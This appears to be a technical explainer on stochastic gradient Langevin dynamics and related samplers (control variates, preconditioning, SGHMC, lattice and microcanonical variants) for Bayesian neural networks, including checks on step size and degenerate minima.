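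One step size cannot produce this match in every direction. Suppose we add a second parameter to the toy model, the mean of 10,000 measurements whose variance is 100 instead of 1. Its posterior precision is 100 and its gradient-noise variance is 10⁴. With the same step size of 4×10⁻⁶, SGD produces only 1% of the correct variance for this parameter, while SGLD produces 1.01 times the correct variance. SGD fails because gradient noise is weak in directions where the data constrain the parameters only weakly, and the posterior is wide in those directions. In a model that fits the data well, SGD spreads about equally in all directions, regardless of the posterior's shape.

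In much of its practical use, SGLD behaves like SGD. An ordinary learning rate r corresponds to ε = 2r/N, so keeping r fixed as the dataset grows shrinks ε in proportion to 1/N. The gradient-noise variance V grows as N², so εV/4 grows in proportion to N. Suppose the toy model had a million measurements, with minibatches of 100 and ε = 0.1/N. The chain's variance would be 257 times the posterior's with injected noise and 256 times without it. Either way, the chain would be about 16 times too wide, and the injected noise would hardly matter.

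Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove this for a broader class of models. They assume that each example's loss is convex, with bounded second, third and fourth derivatives, and that the total loss curves upwards in every direction by an amount proportional to N. Under these conditions, with ε proportional to 1/N, the distance between the stationary distributions of SGLD and SGD shrinks as 1/√N. The posterior's covariance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the covariances of SGLD and SGD do not.

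The mean can also be wrong when the posterior is not Gaussian. If the posterior is lopsided, a chain that spreads too far moves further along the gentler slope, which shifts its average. Brosse and colleagues ran a two-parameter logistic regression on N data points, with N between 100 and 100,000. The distance between the chain's average and the posterior's peak fell in proportion to 1/N with full gradients, but levelled off with SGLD and SGD.

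To avoid this, the user can shrink ε faster than 1/N or increase the minibatch size n with N. Brosse and colleagues show that if ε is proportional to N^(−b) and n to N^a, a and b should add up to 2. The total computation is then proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors, for any such a and b. This agrees with the toy model, in which reaching a fixed relative error takes a fixed number of passes over the data.

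### What the convergence theory guarantees

The best shrinking schedule, with εₜ proportional to t^(−1/3), balances random error against bias. If the steps shrink as t^(−γ), with γ below one half, the simulated diffusion time after t steps is proportional to t^(1−γ). Random error falls as one over the square root of that time, or t^(−(1−γ)/2). The bias is proportional to the recent step sizes, so it falls as t^(−γ). The two rates are equal at γ = 1/3, where both errors fall as t^(−1/3). Random error dominates if the steps shrink faster, because the chain simulates too little diffusion time, and bias dominates if they shrink more slowly.

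The abstract of the paper by Teh and colleagues gives t^(−1/3) as the rate for the mean squared error, but their theorem and simulations show that it is the rate for the root mean squared error. This result describes very long runs. They also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-corrected Langevin algorithm on a logistic regression and found that SGLD can do better when there is only enough computation for a few passes through the data.

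For fixed steps, Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error of an average over K steps by

C (ε² + 1/(Kε)),

where C depends on the model and the minibatch size. The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the random error from a finite run. The best ε is proportional to K^(−1/3), which makes the typical error proportional to K^(−1/3) as well. A fixed step size that suits the length of the run is therefore as good as the best shrinking schedule, up to a constant factor. Vollmer and colleagues remark that this agreement was not widely known.

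In the toy model, suppose we estimate the posterior variance from a million steps, or 10,000 passes through the data. The best fixed step size is then about 1.5×10⁻⁷, which gives a bias of about 4% and a random error of about 5%. Halving both errors takes eight times as many steps. Some schedules alternate between large and small steps instead of fixing ε or shrinking it steadily, mainly to reach other modes.

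Vollmer and colleagues also used a Gaussian model with 1,000 data points to compare minibatch sizes at equal computation. Small minibatches reduced the error faster at first, but their error levelled off at a higher value. When they searched for the settings that would reach a target error with the least computation, the best minibatch size grew as the target became stricter, until the minibatch contained the whole dataset. SGLD therefore has the clearest advantage when a rough estimate is enough.

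These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Vollmer and colleagues require a smooth log posterior whose gradient has bounded derivatives and pulls towards the centre more strongly as distance grows. Teh and colleagues allow more general posteriors, but their conditions typically exclude heavy tails, where the gradient approaches zero far from the centre. Neural networks violate these smoothness conditions, and their losses lack the convexity that Brosse and colleagues require. The theory helps to explain which errors to look for in a network, but it does not bound them.

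### Control variates

Since gradient noise causes most of the error, the obvious remedy is to reduce it without using more data per step. Control variates do this by comparing each example's gradient with its gradient at a fixed reference point θ*, usually near the posterior's peak. Let gᵢ(θ) be the gradient of example i's log-likelihood and G(θ*) the sum of these gradients over the whole dataset at the reference point. The minibatch estimate of the likelihood's gradient becomes

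G(θ*) + (N/n) Σ [gᵢ(θ) − gᵢ(θ*)].

The estimate is still correct on average. Its noise now comes only from differences in how the examples' gradients change between θ* and θ, and is small when the two points are close.

In the toy model, gᵢ(θ) is the i-th measurement minus θ, so the difference gᵢ(θ) − gᵢ(θ*) is the same for every example and the noise disappears. At ε = 10⁻⁵, control variates reduce the variance from 3.6 to 1.03 times the correct value. Plain SGLD needs steps of 10⁻⁷ to achieve this. Each step with control variates evaluates two gradients per example, unless the user has stored those at θ*. Even counting both, the chain's position becomes nearly uncorrelated with its earlier position after the equivalent of 0.4 passes through the data, compared with 20 for plain SGLD at 10⁻⁷.

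Most models retain some noise because their curvature differs between examples. Brosse and colleagues show that, under their convexity assumptions, control variates still reduce the chain's error to the level of full-gradient Langevin steps. The number of steps is about the same, so after the initial search for θ*, which takes computation proportional to N, the computation no longer grows with N. On a logistic regression with up to 100,000 examples from the covertype dataset, the variance of the gradient estimate grew as N with control variates and as N² without them. For large N, SGLD and SGD had almost the same test likelihood, and SGLD with control variates did better.

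This approach depends on the chain staying near the reference point θ*, which is hard to ensure in a neural network. If per-example gradients at θ and θ* have equal variance and correlation ρ, their difference has 2(1 − ρ) times that variance, so the control variate adds noise when ρ falls below one half. A chain that moves far within a mode, or to another mode, can easily reach weights where the gradients no longer resemble those at θ*.

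Two variants update the reference point as the chain moves. SVRG-Langevin dynamics periodically recomputes the full gradient at a new reference point, which takes an extra pass through the data each time. SAGA-Langevin dynamics stores the latest gradient of each example. For 50,000 examples and a network with a million weights, that is 50 billion numbers, or about 200 gigabytes at four bytes each. Brosse and colleagues note that precise bounds on the sampling error of both methods exist only for posteriors with a single, well-curved peak.

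### Counting gradient noise as part of the injected noise

Another approach keeps the gradient noise and injects less noise to compensate. The minibatch already contributes ε²V/4 of the required variance ε, so the sampler only needs to inject ε − ε²V/4. The numerator in the formula for the stationary variance then becomes 1, leaving only the small finite-step error. At ε = 4×10⁻⁶ in the toy model, the variance to inject is zero, which is why plain SGD had nearly the right variance there. With larger steps, the gradient noise alone exceeds the required variance, and injecting noise cannot reduce it.

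Vollmer and colleagues' modified SGLD is a version of this that multiplies the injected noise by 1 − εV/8, reducing the noise variance by ε²V/4 to leading order. In the toy model, this lowers the variance at ε = 10⁻⁶ from 1.25 to 1.02 times the correct value. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the variance only falls from 3.6 to 2.6 times the correct value, and above about 1.6×10⁻⁵ the modified version is worse than ordinary SGLD. Vollmer and colleagues saw the same reversal in their own Gaussian model, where ordinary SGLD did better at large step sizes with minibatches of 10 out of 1,000 examples. When ε is proportional to 1/N, they find that the minibatch must grow at least as fast as √N to control the modified version's error.

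Vollmer and colleagues contrast their method with stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, which Ahn, Korattikara and Welling proposed in 2012. Fisher scoring adjusts the injected noise to match the Gaussian shape that the posterior approaches when there is enough data. The correction by Vollmer and colleagues is local and uses the gradient noise at the current weights.

The number of entries in the matrix V is the square of the number of weights, so V is too big to estimate or store for a large network. Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches*, avoid needing the full matrix by keeping gradient noise small relative to the total noise. Their pseudo-Langevin method gives each weight a velocity, a mass and friction. It estimates the gradient-noise variance of each weight separately and subtracts it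 from the noise it injects. If gradient noise makes up too large a share of a weight's total noise, the method increases that weight's mass so that it moves in smaller steps. In their validation runs the share was 3%, which is small enough for the method to ignore correlations between the gradient noise of different weights.

To estimate the variances, the sampler has to draw many minibatches at the same weights. It does this often early in a run and less often once the chain has stabilized, when the extra computation becomes a small part of the total.

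Zambon and colleagues compared the method with HMC on a network with 11,160 weights and synthetic data in ten classes. At a range of temperatures, the average loss, squared weight size and training error were within about 2% of HMC's values. This is encouraging, but the distributions could still differ in other respects.

They also measured how fast five samplers moved through weight space per second of computing. HMC was efficient for the smallest network because the graphics card could process the whole dataset in parallel. For the largest network, with about a million weights, pseudo-Langevin moved fastest. A preconditioned form of SGLD came second, but the squared size of its weights was about 30% larger than pseudo-Langevin's. The other three samplers barely left their starting points.

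The speed comparison used tempered versions of the posterior, not the posterior itself. Zambon and colleagues define temperature relative to the mean loss and used the same value for every network, although larger networks had more training data. On the scale where the posterior has T = 1, the temperature was about 0.06 for the smallest network and 5 for the largest.

### Metropolis tests with fewer full passes

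The methods described so far reduce the bias but do not remove it. The sampler in *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients*, by Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin, removes it with an occasional Metropolis test on the full dataset. Garriga-Alonso (2021), in *Training neural networks with corrected Langevin dynamics and stochastic gradients*, puts the slowdown from the test at 2–5%. One extra pass through the data for every 20 to 50 passes of minibatch steps would account for this slowdown.

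Each test covers all the steps since the previous test, so their errors add up in the acceptance ratio. If the steps are too large, the test rejects most stretches and wastes the computation spent on them. The user must still choose a small enough step size, but can now recognize a bad choice by its low acceptance rate. Garriga-Alonso presents this as a benefit in its own right, since a practitioner can use the ratio just to monitor the error and apply the full correction only if necessary.

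A full-data acceptance test can work badly with minibatches. Zambon and colleagues compared five samplers, including a version of HMC that follows the loss of a single minibatch for a short time and then applies the test with all the data. This version was the slowest of the five at every network size. The loss of one minibatch resembles the full loss only near the starting point, so only very short moves had a reasonable chance of acceptance.

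Running the test itself on a minibatch removes the full pass, but the chain then samples a different distribution. In *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*, Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2026) explain that the minibatch version of MALA, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, samples a surrogate posterior that uses information from fewer examples. In the toy model, a posterior based on 100 of the 10,000 measurements would be ten times too wide. Their method, csMALA, adds a simple correction term to the test, and the distance between the surrogate and the true posterior then shrinks as the dataset grows.

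Bieringer and colleagues also prove results for neural networks, which is rare in this literature. For shallow networks, they analyse the size of regions of high posterior probability and how often these regions contain the true function. For deep networks, they show that the surrogate posterior concentrates around the truth at the best possible rate. These results concern the distribution that csMALA targets and do not establish how quickly a chain would explore it.

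### Steps of a fixed length

*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* changes the form of the step. In the lattice random walk, every weight moves by exactly √ε, either up or down, and the gradient affects only the probability of each direction. If g is the minibatch gradient of the log posterior for one weight, the weight moves up with probability

½ + (√ε/4) g

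and down otherwise. The average move is εg/2, the same as in SGLD, but the squared length of the move is always ε. A noisy gradient can send a weight in the wrong direction, but it cannot make the step longer.

For a single weight with a Gaussian posterior, this removes the error completely. The average of x² changes by −εA·s + ε at each step, which is zero when s = 1/A. But when the gradient is too large, the formula gives a probability below 0 or above 1. The algorithm then sets it to 0 or 1, which weakens the pull towards the centre.

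In the toy model, this happens in about 5% of steps at ε = 10⁻⁶, and the variance is about 1.05 times the correct value, compared with 1.25 times for SGLD. At ε = 10⁻⁵, it happens in more than half of the steps, and the variance is about 2.1 times the correct value, compared with 3.6 times for SGLD. With several weights, some gradient noise remains even without the cut-off, because noise that affects two weights together makes their moves correlated.

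The first test of the lattice walk was a linear regression with 20 parameters and 1,000 data points, for which the exact posterior is available. Accuracy was measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the samples and the posterior. This is zero for identical distributions, but even perfect samples would give about 0.055 in this experiment because the sample size is limited. With minibatches of 16 and the larger of two initial step sizes, the divergence was 7.2 for SGLD and 2.3 for the lattice walk. With the smaller initial step size, it was 0.175 for SGLD and 0.070 for the lattice walk. The two methods were about equally accurate with small steps and minibatches of 128 or more. The lattice walk needed roughly half the minibatch size to reach the same accuracy as SGLD.

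The results were less consistent for a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases. With the largest steps and one example per minibatch, only SGLD diverged, but the lattice walk still fit poorly, with a divergence of 8.4 from the reference. At a middle step size, SGLD was closer to the reference for every minibatch size tested from 8 to 64. With minibatches of 32, for example, its divergence was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the lattice walk. This contradicts the paper's description of the lattice walk as consistently better.

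The breast cancer experiment also shows that the step size can be too small. With minibatches of 64, SGLD's divergence fell from 3.5 to 0.18 when the initial step size was reduced tenfold, but rose to 1.2 when it was reduced tenfold again. Each chain ran for only 1,000 steps, probably too few for the smallest step size.

The test closest to a neural network used film reviews. A language model with 350 million parameters converted each review into a list of numbers, and the samplers sampled only the weights of a small two-layer classifier on top. SGLD lost accuracy with small minibatches, but the lattice walk did not. SGLD also stayed stable when the size of its gradient term was limited, so much of the lattice walk's benefit may come from limiting the effect of very large gradients. The test had no reference posterior, so it cannot show which method sampled the posterior more accurately.

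### Checking a step size

A practitioner can start by estimating the ratio εV/4 after burn-in, holding the weights fixed, drawing a few hundred minibatches and measuring how much the gradient for each weight varies. A ratio of 0.1 means that the chain's variance in that weight's direction is about 10% too large and its standard deviation about 5%. Measuring each weight separately can miss directions in which the noise of many weights adds up, so it is safer to aim for a ratio well below the acceptable error. The noise changes as the chain moves, so Zambon and colleagues repeat the measurement during the run.

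The most direct test is to halve the step size and see whether the answer changes. Majka and colleagues start pairs of chains at the same point, one with step size ε and the other with ε/2, and keep halving ε until the average squared difference between their end points is below half the acceptable squared error. This works when the posterior has a single well-curved peak. In a neural network, two chains can drift apart for reasons unrelated to the step size, so it makes more sense to compare averages, such as the predicted probabilities on a validation set, over several chains at each step size. The chains with half the step size need twice as many steps to cover the same simulated time.

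When the error is proportional to ε, comparing runs at two step sizes also gives an estimate of the remaining error. In the toy model, the chain's variance is 1.253 times the correct value at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 1.126 times at half that step size. The ratio falls by 0.127, almost exactly the excess that remains, so doubling the second ratio and subtracting the first gives 1.00, the correct value. This extrapolation is less reliable at larger steps or with a more complicated posterior. Chains stuck in the same mode will also give similar results, so the comparison tests only the part of the posterior they have reached.

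Doubling the minibatch at the same ε helps find the source of an error. If the spread of the samples shrinks, gradient noise was widening it, and the user can take smaller steps, keep the larger minibatch or use one of the corrections above. If nothing changes but halving ε makes a difference, the error comes from the finite step size, and a correction for gradient noise will not help. For a new architecture, it is also worth running HMC on a version small enough for full-data gradients, as Zambon and colleagues did, and comparing the average loss and the size of the weights before moving to the full network.

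## What helps when the loss is steep in some directions and flat in others?

SGLD uses the same step size for every weight, which can make it slow even within a single region of the posterior. A network's loss usually rises steeply in some directions and barely changes in others. A step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress along the flat ones.

A Gaussian posterior over two weights with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1 has precisions of 10,000 and 1. With full-data gradients, SGLD is unstable when ε exceeds 4 divided by the larger precision, which is 4×10⁻⁴. At a tenth of this limit, the chain's variance in the steep direction is 11% too large, and its position there loses most of its dependence on the starting point in about 5 steps. In the flat direction, this takes about 50,000 steps. The chain must therefore run long enough to explore the flat direction with a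 step size limited by the steep one. Changing ε speeds up or slows down both directions together, so the flat direction still takes about 10,000 times as many steps.

### A step size for each weight

Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size by multiplying ε by a factor Gᵢ:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + (ε/2) Gᵢ gᵢ + η, with η drawn from N(0, εGᵢ),

where gᵢ is the estimated gradient of the log posterior for weight i. The noise variance needs the same factor as the gradient. If only the gradient were multiplied by Gᵢ, the chain's variance would be off by a factor of 1/Gᵢ. In the two-weight example, setting each Gᵢ to one over the precision makes both directions equally fast, at about 5 steps each. The method is then the same as ordinary SGLD in rescaled coordinates where the posterior is round.

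Dividing the step size by the precision also evens out the error from gradient noise. In a model that fits its data well, the gradient-noise variance V is roughly N/n times the precision, so the ratio of gradient noise to injected noise becomes roughly the same in every direction.

The precisions of a neural network's posterior are unknown, so a sampler has to estimate them as it runs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed the estimate from RMSProp, an optimiser that takes smaller steps for weights with large recent gradients. For each weight, the sampler keeps a running average v of the squared minibatch gradient ḡ:

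v ← a·v + (1 − a)·ḡ², G = 1/(c + √v).

The default a = 0.99 averages over roughly the last 100 steps, and c = 10⁻⁵ prevents division by zero. The extra computation per step is trivial.

RMSProp corrects only part of the imbalance. In a Gaussian posterior, the typical size of the gradient is proportional to the square root of the precision, so G is inversely proportional to that square root rather than to the precision itself. In the two-weight example, the flat direction would take about 500 steps instead of 50,000, which is still 100 times as many as the steep direction.

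### The correction term

When G changes with the weights, the sampler also needs a correction Γ. The full update is

θ ← θ + (ε/2) [G g + Γ] + η, with η drawn from N(0, εG).

When G scales each weight separately, Γᵢ is the derivative of Gᵢ with respect to θᵢ. Plain SGLD doesn't need this term because its G is constant, which makes Γᵢ zero.

Without Γ, the particles in the earlier argument for the Langevin diffusion settle into the wrong density. In one dimension, the drift produces a flow of ½Gp∇log π and the noise produces a flow of −½∇(Gp). These flows cancel when Gp is proportional to π, so the particles settle into a density proportional to π/G instead of π. They take larger steps where G is large, so they leave those places sooner and spend too little time there.

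The error can be severe. Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian and G responds instantly to the full-data gradient, so that G = 1/(c + |θ|). The chain then samples a density proportional to (c + |θ|)·exp(−θ²/2), which is almost zero at the posterior's peak. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024) demonstrated this kind of failure in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, with the sampled distribution having a deep minimum at the target's maximum. They concluded that computationally light adaptive methods of this type "simply do not work".

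Li and colleagues nevertheless recommended leaving Γ out to save computation. They proved that this adds at most a term of order (1 − a)²/a³ to the mean squared error, or about 0.0001 times a constant for a = 0.99. The term is small because the newest gradient has a weight of only 1 − a in the running average. But if the chain moves little in 100 steps, the average mostly reflects gradients near its current position, so G still depends on position and the density shifts towards π/G. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang likewise argue in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) that averaging makes Γ smaller but doesn't remove the bias unless G is nearly constant wherever the posterior is high.

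G may be close to constant in a network trained with small minibatches, because much of v then comes from gradient noise, which doesn't vanish at the peak as the full gradient does. A user can also estimate G during burn-in and then freeze it, since a constant G needs no correction.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the main benefit of preconditioning was speed. On a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 0.16 and 1, it gave a more accurate covariance and less correlated samples, especially at large step sizes. On the a9a dataset that Welling and Teh had used, preconditioned and plain SGLD both reached a test error of 14.85%, but the preconditioned sampler took fewer than 4,000 steps and the plain one took at least twice as many.

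They also trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units had a test error of 1.24% with preconditioning, 1.40% with plain SGLD and 1.39% with RMSProp used as an ordinary optimiser. These figures measure prediction, so they cannot show whether leaving out Γ distorted the posterior. A more direct test compared weight estimates for a logistic regression with 690 data points against those from a long HMC run. The preconditioned sampler's estimates were more accurate than plain SGLD's.

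### Momentum and friction

Another way to cross a flat direction faster is to keep moving the same way for many steps. SGLD adds fresh noise at each step, so it moves along a flat direction in a random walk and often retraces its path. HMC keeps its direction for longer by giving the weights a velocity r that carries over between steps. In the two-weight example, a time step h of 0.0063 gives roughly the same 11% error in the steep direction. At a typical speed of 1, the HMC chain crosses one standard deviation of the flat direction in about 160 steps. The number of steps grows with the ratio of the standard deviations (100) rather than the ratio of the variances (10,000).

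HMC no longer samples the posterior correctly if we replace its full gradients with minibatch gradients. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, compare the weights to a hockey puck sliding over uneven ice in a random wind. The wind, which represents the minibatch noise, keeps adding energy, and nothing removes it. They prove that the entropy of the puck's distribution keeps rising, which pushes the distribution towards a uniform one. A Metropolis test could correct this, but only with frequent passes through the full dataset.

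Their solution is friction, as if the puck were sliding on asphalt. With unit mass, stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC) updates the weights and the velocity as follows:

θ ← θ + h r

r ← r + h g − h C r + ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, 2h(C − B)).

Here C is the friction, g is the minibatch gradient of the log posterior, and B = hV/2 accounts for the gradient noise. The injected noise keeps the velocity at its correct variance of 1. At that variance, each step of friction removes about 2hC and gradient noise adds h²V = 2hB, so the injected noise must supply the difference, 2h(C − B), which requires C to be at least B. As Fearnhead and colleagues explain, friction also makes the effect of past gradient errors decay geometrically, so the errors cannot build up.

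SGLD is the extreme case in which friction removes all the previous velocity at every step. When hC = 1, the two updates reduce to a single SGLD step with ε = 2h².

Momentum reduces the error from finite steps but does little about gradient noise. If the user ignores B, the velocity's variance is too large by a factor of 1 + hV/(2C). With strong friction, the chain moves as fast as SGLD with ε = 2h/C, which has the same relative excess variance, εV/4. Doing better requires either subtracting an estimate of V, as in the pseudo-Langevin method of Zambon and colleagues, or using less noisy gradients.

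### Changing the step size along the way

Some posteriors have regions where the curvature changes from place to place, such as a wide basin that narrows into a funnel. A step that suits the basin is too large for the funnel. Rajpal and colleagues' method, SA-SGLD, tracks a running average ζ of the squared gradient norm and uses it to set the step size for all weights together:

Δt = ψ(ζ)·Δτ,

where Δτ is a fixed base step and ψ falls from an upper limit M to a lower limit m as the gradients grow. In their main network experiment, m was 0.5 and M was 2, so the step size could vary by a factor of four.

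SA-SGLD avoids the correction Γ by weighting each sample by its step size. Unweighted samples follow a density proportional to π/ψ, because the chain takes more steps where steps are short. Multiplying by the step size cancels the 1/ψ. Welling and Teh's weighted average for shrinking steps works the same way. Weighting by step size requires all network parameters to share one step-size factor, because if each has its own, generally no single weighting of the samples undoes the distortion.

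Rajpal and colleagues prove that the weighted averages have a bias proportional to the base step if the gradient doesn't change too abruptly. But in the two-weight example, SA-SGLD cannot speed up movement along the flat direction relative to the steep one, because both share the same step size.

On MNIST, SA-SGLD's benefit depended on the prior. With a Gaussian prior, it and SGLD performed equally well. With a horseshoe prior, which pushes most weights towards zero and creates narrow funnels, SA-SGLD lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.086 to 0.080 and raised accuracy from 98.03% to 98.12%. These gains are small, though the paper calls them substantial. The paper's formula for predictions also weights all samples equally, whereas the theory requires weighting them by step size. The stability result is more convincing. SGLD diverged at step sizes of 0.45 to 0.55, while SA-SGLD still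 worked with an average step size of 0.5.

### Sweeping through the minibatches and back

In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) reduce the effect of gradient noise by changing the order of the minibatches. They start from UBU, an accurate method for simulating motion with velocity and friction. UBU moves the weights for half a time step without a gradient, which can be solved exactly, then changes the velocity using one gradient, and then moves the weights for another half step. With full-data gradients, its error is proportional to the square of the time step h, so halving h cuts the error to a quarter. Drawing minibatches independently at each step makes the bias proportional to h instead.

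Paulin and colleagues' method, SMS-UBU, splits the dataset at random into minibatches, uses each one once, then repeats them in reverse order. The errors of individual minibatches largely cancel over the two passes. For d weights and step size h, they prove a bias of order h²√d, using only one minibatch gradient per step. The proof assumes a posterior with a single, well-curved peak. The simplest version of the bound also requires very small steps and contains the number of minibatches to the power 2.5, so the advantage at practical step sizes may be smaller than the formula suggests.

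The reverse sweep may not be essential. In a one-dimensional test with two minibatches, UBU did about as well when it used every minibatch once per pass in a random order. Most of the improvement there seems to come from using all the data equally often.

A network's posterior doesn't have a single well-curved peak, so Paulin and colleagues sample a local version of it. They train a network with Adam for 15 passes, then average the weights over five more (stochastic weight averaging, or SWA). They add a penalty that keeps the weights near this average and run SMS-UBU for 40 passes, discarding the first ten. Four chains started near the same SWA solution reached similar training losses, which suggests they mixed well within the region.

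They tested this on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), hair colour in celebrity photos (Celeb-A) and pneumonia in chest X-rays, using networks with about 0.9 to 1.6 million weights. On all three datasets, ensembles of sampled networks were slightly more accurate than equally large ensembles of ordinary or SWA networks. Calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, improved much more than accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, SMS-UBU also beat SGHMC. But SGHMC was run on the whole posterior without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the better sampler from that of staying local.

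A larger network with 73 million weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, gave similar results. Averaged over four runs, sampling cut the calibration error from SWA's 0.014 to 0.005 but raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.8%.

Paulin and colleagues also compared SMS-UBU with a Metropolis-corrected sampler on a logistic regression. The corrected sampler needed a step size 100 times smaller to reach nearly the same calibration, so in this case the speed of SMS-UBU outweighed its remaining bias.

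### Moving at constant speed

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, investigate a sampler that injects no noise at all. In microcanonical dynamics, the weights always move at the same speed, and the gradient only changes their direction u:

dθ = u dt

du = P [ ∇log π/(d − 1) dt + s dW ].

P removes any change along u, which keeps the speed at 1, and s dW is random noise of strength s. The noise can change the direction of travel but cannot add energy. In continuous time, the posterior therefore remains the stationary distribution at any noise strength, as long as the noise is equally strong in every direction. This suggests that gradient noise could replace the injected noise without adding friction or matching the gradient noise's variance.

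Gradient noise, however, is rarely equal in all directions. Sommer and colleagues show that uneven noise makes samplers draw from the wrong distribution. They tested this on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal variances by adding artificial noise to the gradients. When they switched from equal to uneven noise, their bias measure rose from 0.003 to 0.245 for the microcanonical sampler and from 0.033 to 0.184 for SGLD. Rescaling each gradient component by a running estimate of its noise brought the microcanonical sampler's bias down to 0.038. Like Li and colleagues, they leave out the correction for the changing scale.

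Rescaling alone was not enough for larger networks. On one with 428,000 weights, the sampler diverged at every step size tested. The exact dynamics conserve energy, so any change in energy during a step is a sign of numerical error. The final version, pSMILE, uses the energy change to adjust its step size, and it undoes a step if the change exceeds the 98th percentile of the estimated distribution of energy changes. This takes far less computation than a Metropolis test, but a fixed cutoff doesn't guarantee the right stationary distribution.

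pSMILE's results on larger networks were competitive. The strongest competitor was cSGLD, a version of SGLD that alternates between large and small steps. On CIFAR-10 with an 11-million-weight network, ensembles sampled with pSMILE reached 91.4% accuracy, about the same as cSGLD. SGHMC, in a version with RMSProp-style preconditioning, reached 91.0%, and a deep ensemble 90.0%. With a 22-million-weight vision transformer on another image dataset, pSMILE was ahead of cSGLD by about one percentage point.

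pSMILE's clearest advantage was its robustness to the initial step size. Sommer and colleagues varied the initial step size over four orders of magnitude on a language model with 10.8 million weights. pSMILE improved on the trained starting model at every step size they tried, whereas SGHMC became much worse when the step size was badly chosen.

### Minima with no curvature

All these methods have trouble with degenerate minima, where the second derivative of the loss is zero in at least one direction. No rescaling can make the distribution look Gaussian along such a direction.

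Degenerate minima are common in neural networks because many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by two weights outputs w₁w₂x. If the correct output is 2x, every pair with w₁w₂ = 2 fits perfectly, so the minima form a curve. With ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, we can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. If a unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value.

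The products that create these flat directions also make the loss very steep when the weights are large. In the two-weight network, the squared error contains the term w₁²w₂², so its gradient grows with the cube of the distance from the origin when both weights increase together. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) proves the general result for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. With K layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2K in the weights.

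Most proofs that SGLD converges to the whole posterior assume that the change in the gradient between two points is at most proportional to the distance between them. Deep linear networks satisfy this condition only when they have a single layer, and then the minimum isn't degenerate. Networks with more layers also violate the more general condition used by Teh and colleagues. This matters because unadjusted Langevin steps can diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly, as in the earlier example of the density exp(−θ⁴).

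Samplers started at a trained solution often stay nearby and give useful results. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that no existing theory explains why. They propose judging samplers by how well they capture the posterior around a single minimum, without considering whether they move between modes.

### Measuring degeneracy

Their test uses the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. For small δ, the nearby weights whose loss is within δ of the minimum occupy a volume proportional to δ^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A smaller λ therefore means that more of the nearby weights fit almost perfectly. With one weight and a loss of θ², these weights form an interval of length 2√δ, so λ = 1/2. With a loss of θ⁴, the length is 2δ^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A network with d weights has λ =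 d/2 at an ordinary minimum and a smaller value at a degenerate one.

A sampler can estimate λ from the loss alone. It starts at the minimum and runs at temperature T = log N, with a Gaussian penalty to keep it close. The estimate is the average increase in the total loss divided by T. A direction in which the loss rises as θ² contributes T/2 to the average increase, one in which it rises as θ⁴ contributes T/4, and a completely flat one contributes nothing. The estimate will be too high if the sampler moves too far up the slopes and too low if it stays too close to the minimum.

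Nobody can calculate the true λ for most networks, but mathematicians recently derived exact values for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated such networks in four sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, and started each sampler at one of the most degenerate minima. Each run took 50,000 steps with minibatches of 500 from a million data points, and the estimate used only the last 10% of steps.

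One study compared five samplers: plain SGLD, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, a similar version based on Adam, SGHMC, and SGNHT, which adjusts its friction automatically. All five could get the average right at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million, and least certain at 100,000.

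Hitchcock and Hoogland judge the RMSProp version to be the most effective overall, partly because its failures are easy to spot. When the step size is too large, the loss spikes and the estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude. The Adam version gets worse gradually, without an obvious warning.

The ranking was different at less degenerate minima. These tests used networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating the true λ there takes too long for larger ones. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across both kinds of minima, and plain SGLD was also accurate at the less degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions consistently overestimated λ at the less degenerate minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Their implementations leave out Γ, and a density proportional to π/G would push the chain towards steeper places with higher loss.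 This could explain the overestimates, but nobody has tested it.

The benchmark tests only one property of the samples, their average loss, so a correct estimate of λ doesn't prove that the rest of the distribution is right. Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy that other networks can have.

### Attention heads in a transformer

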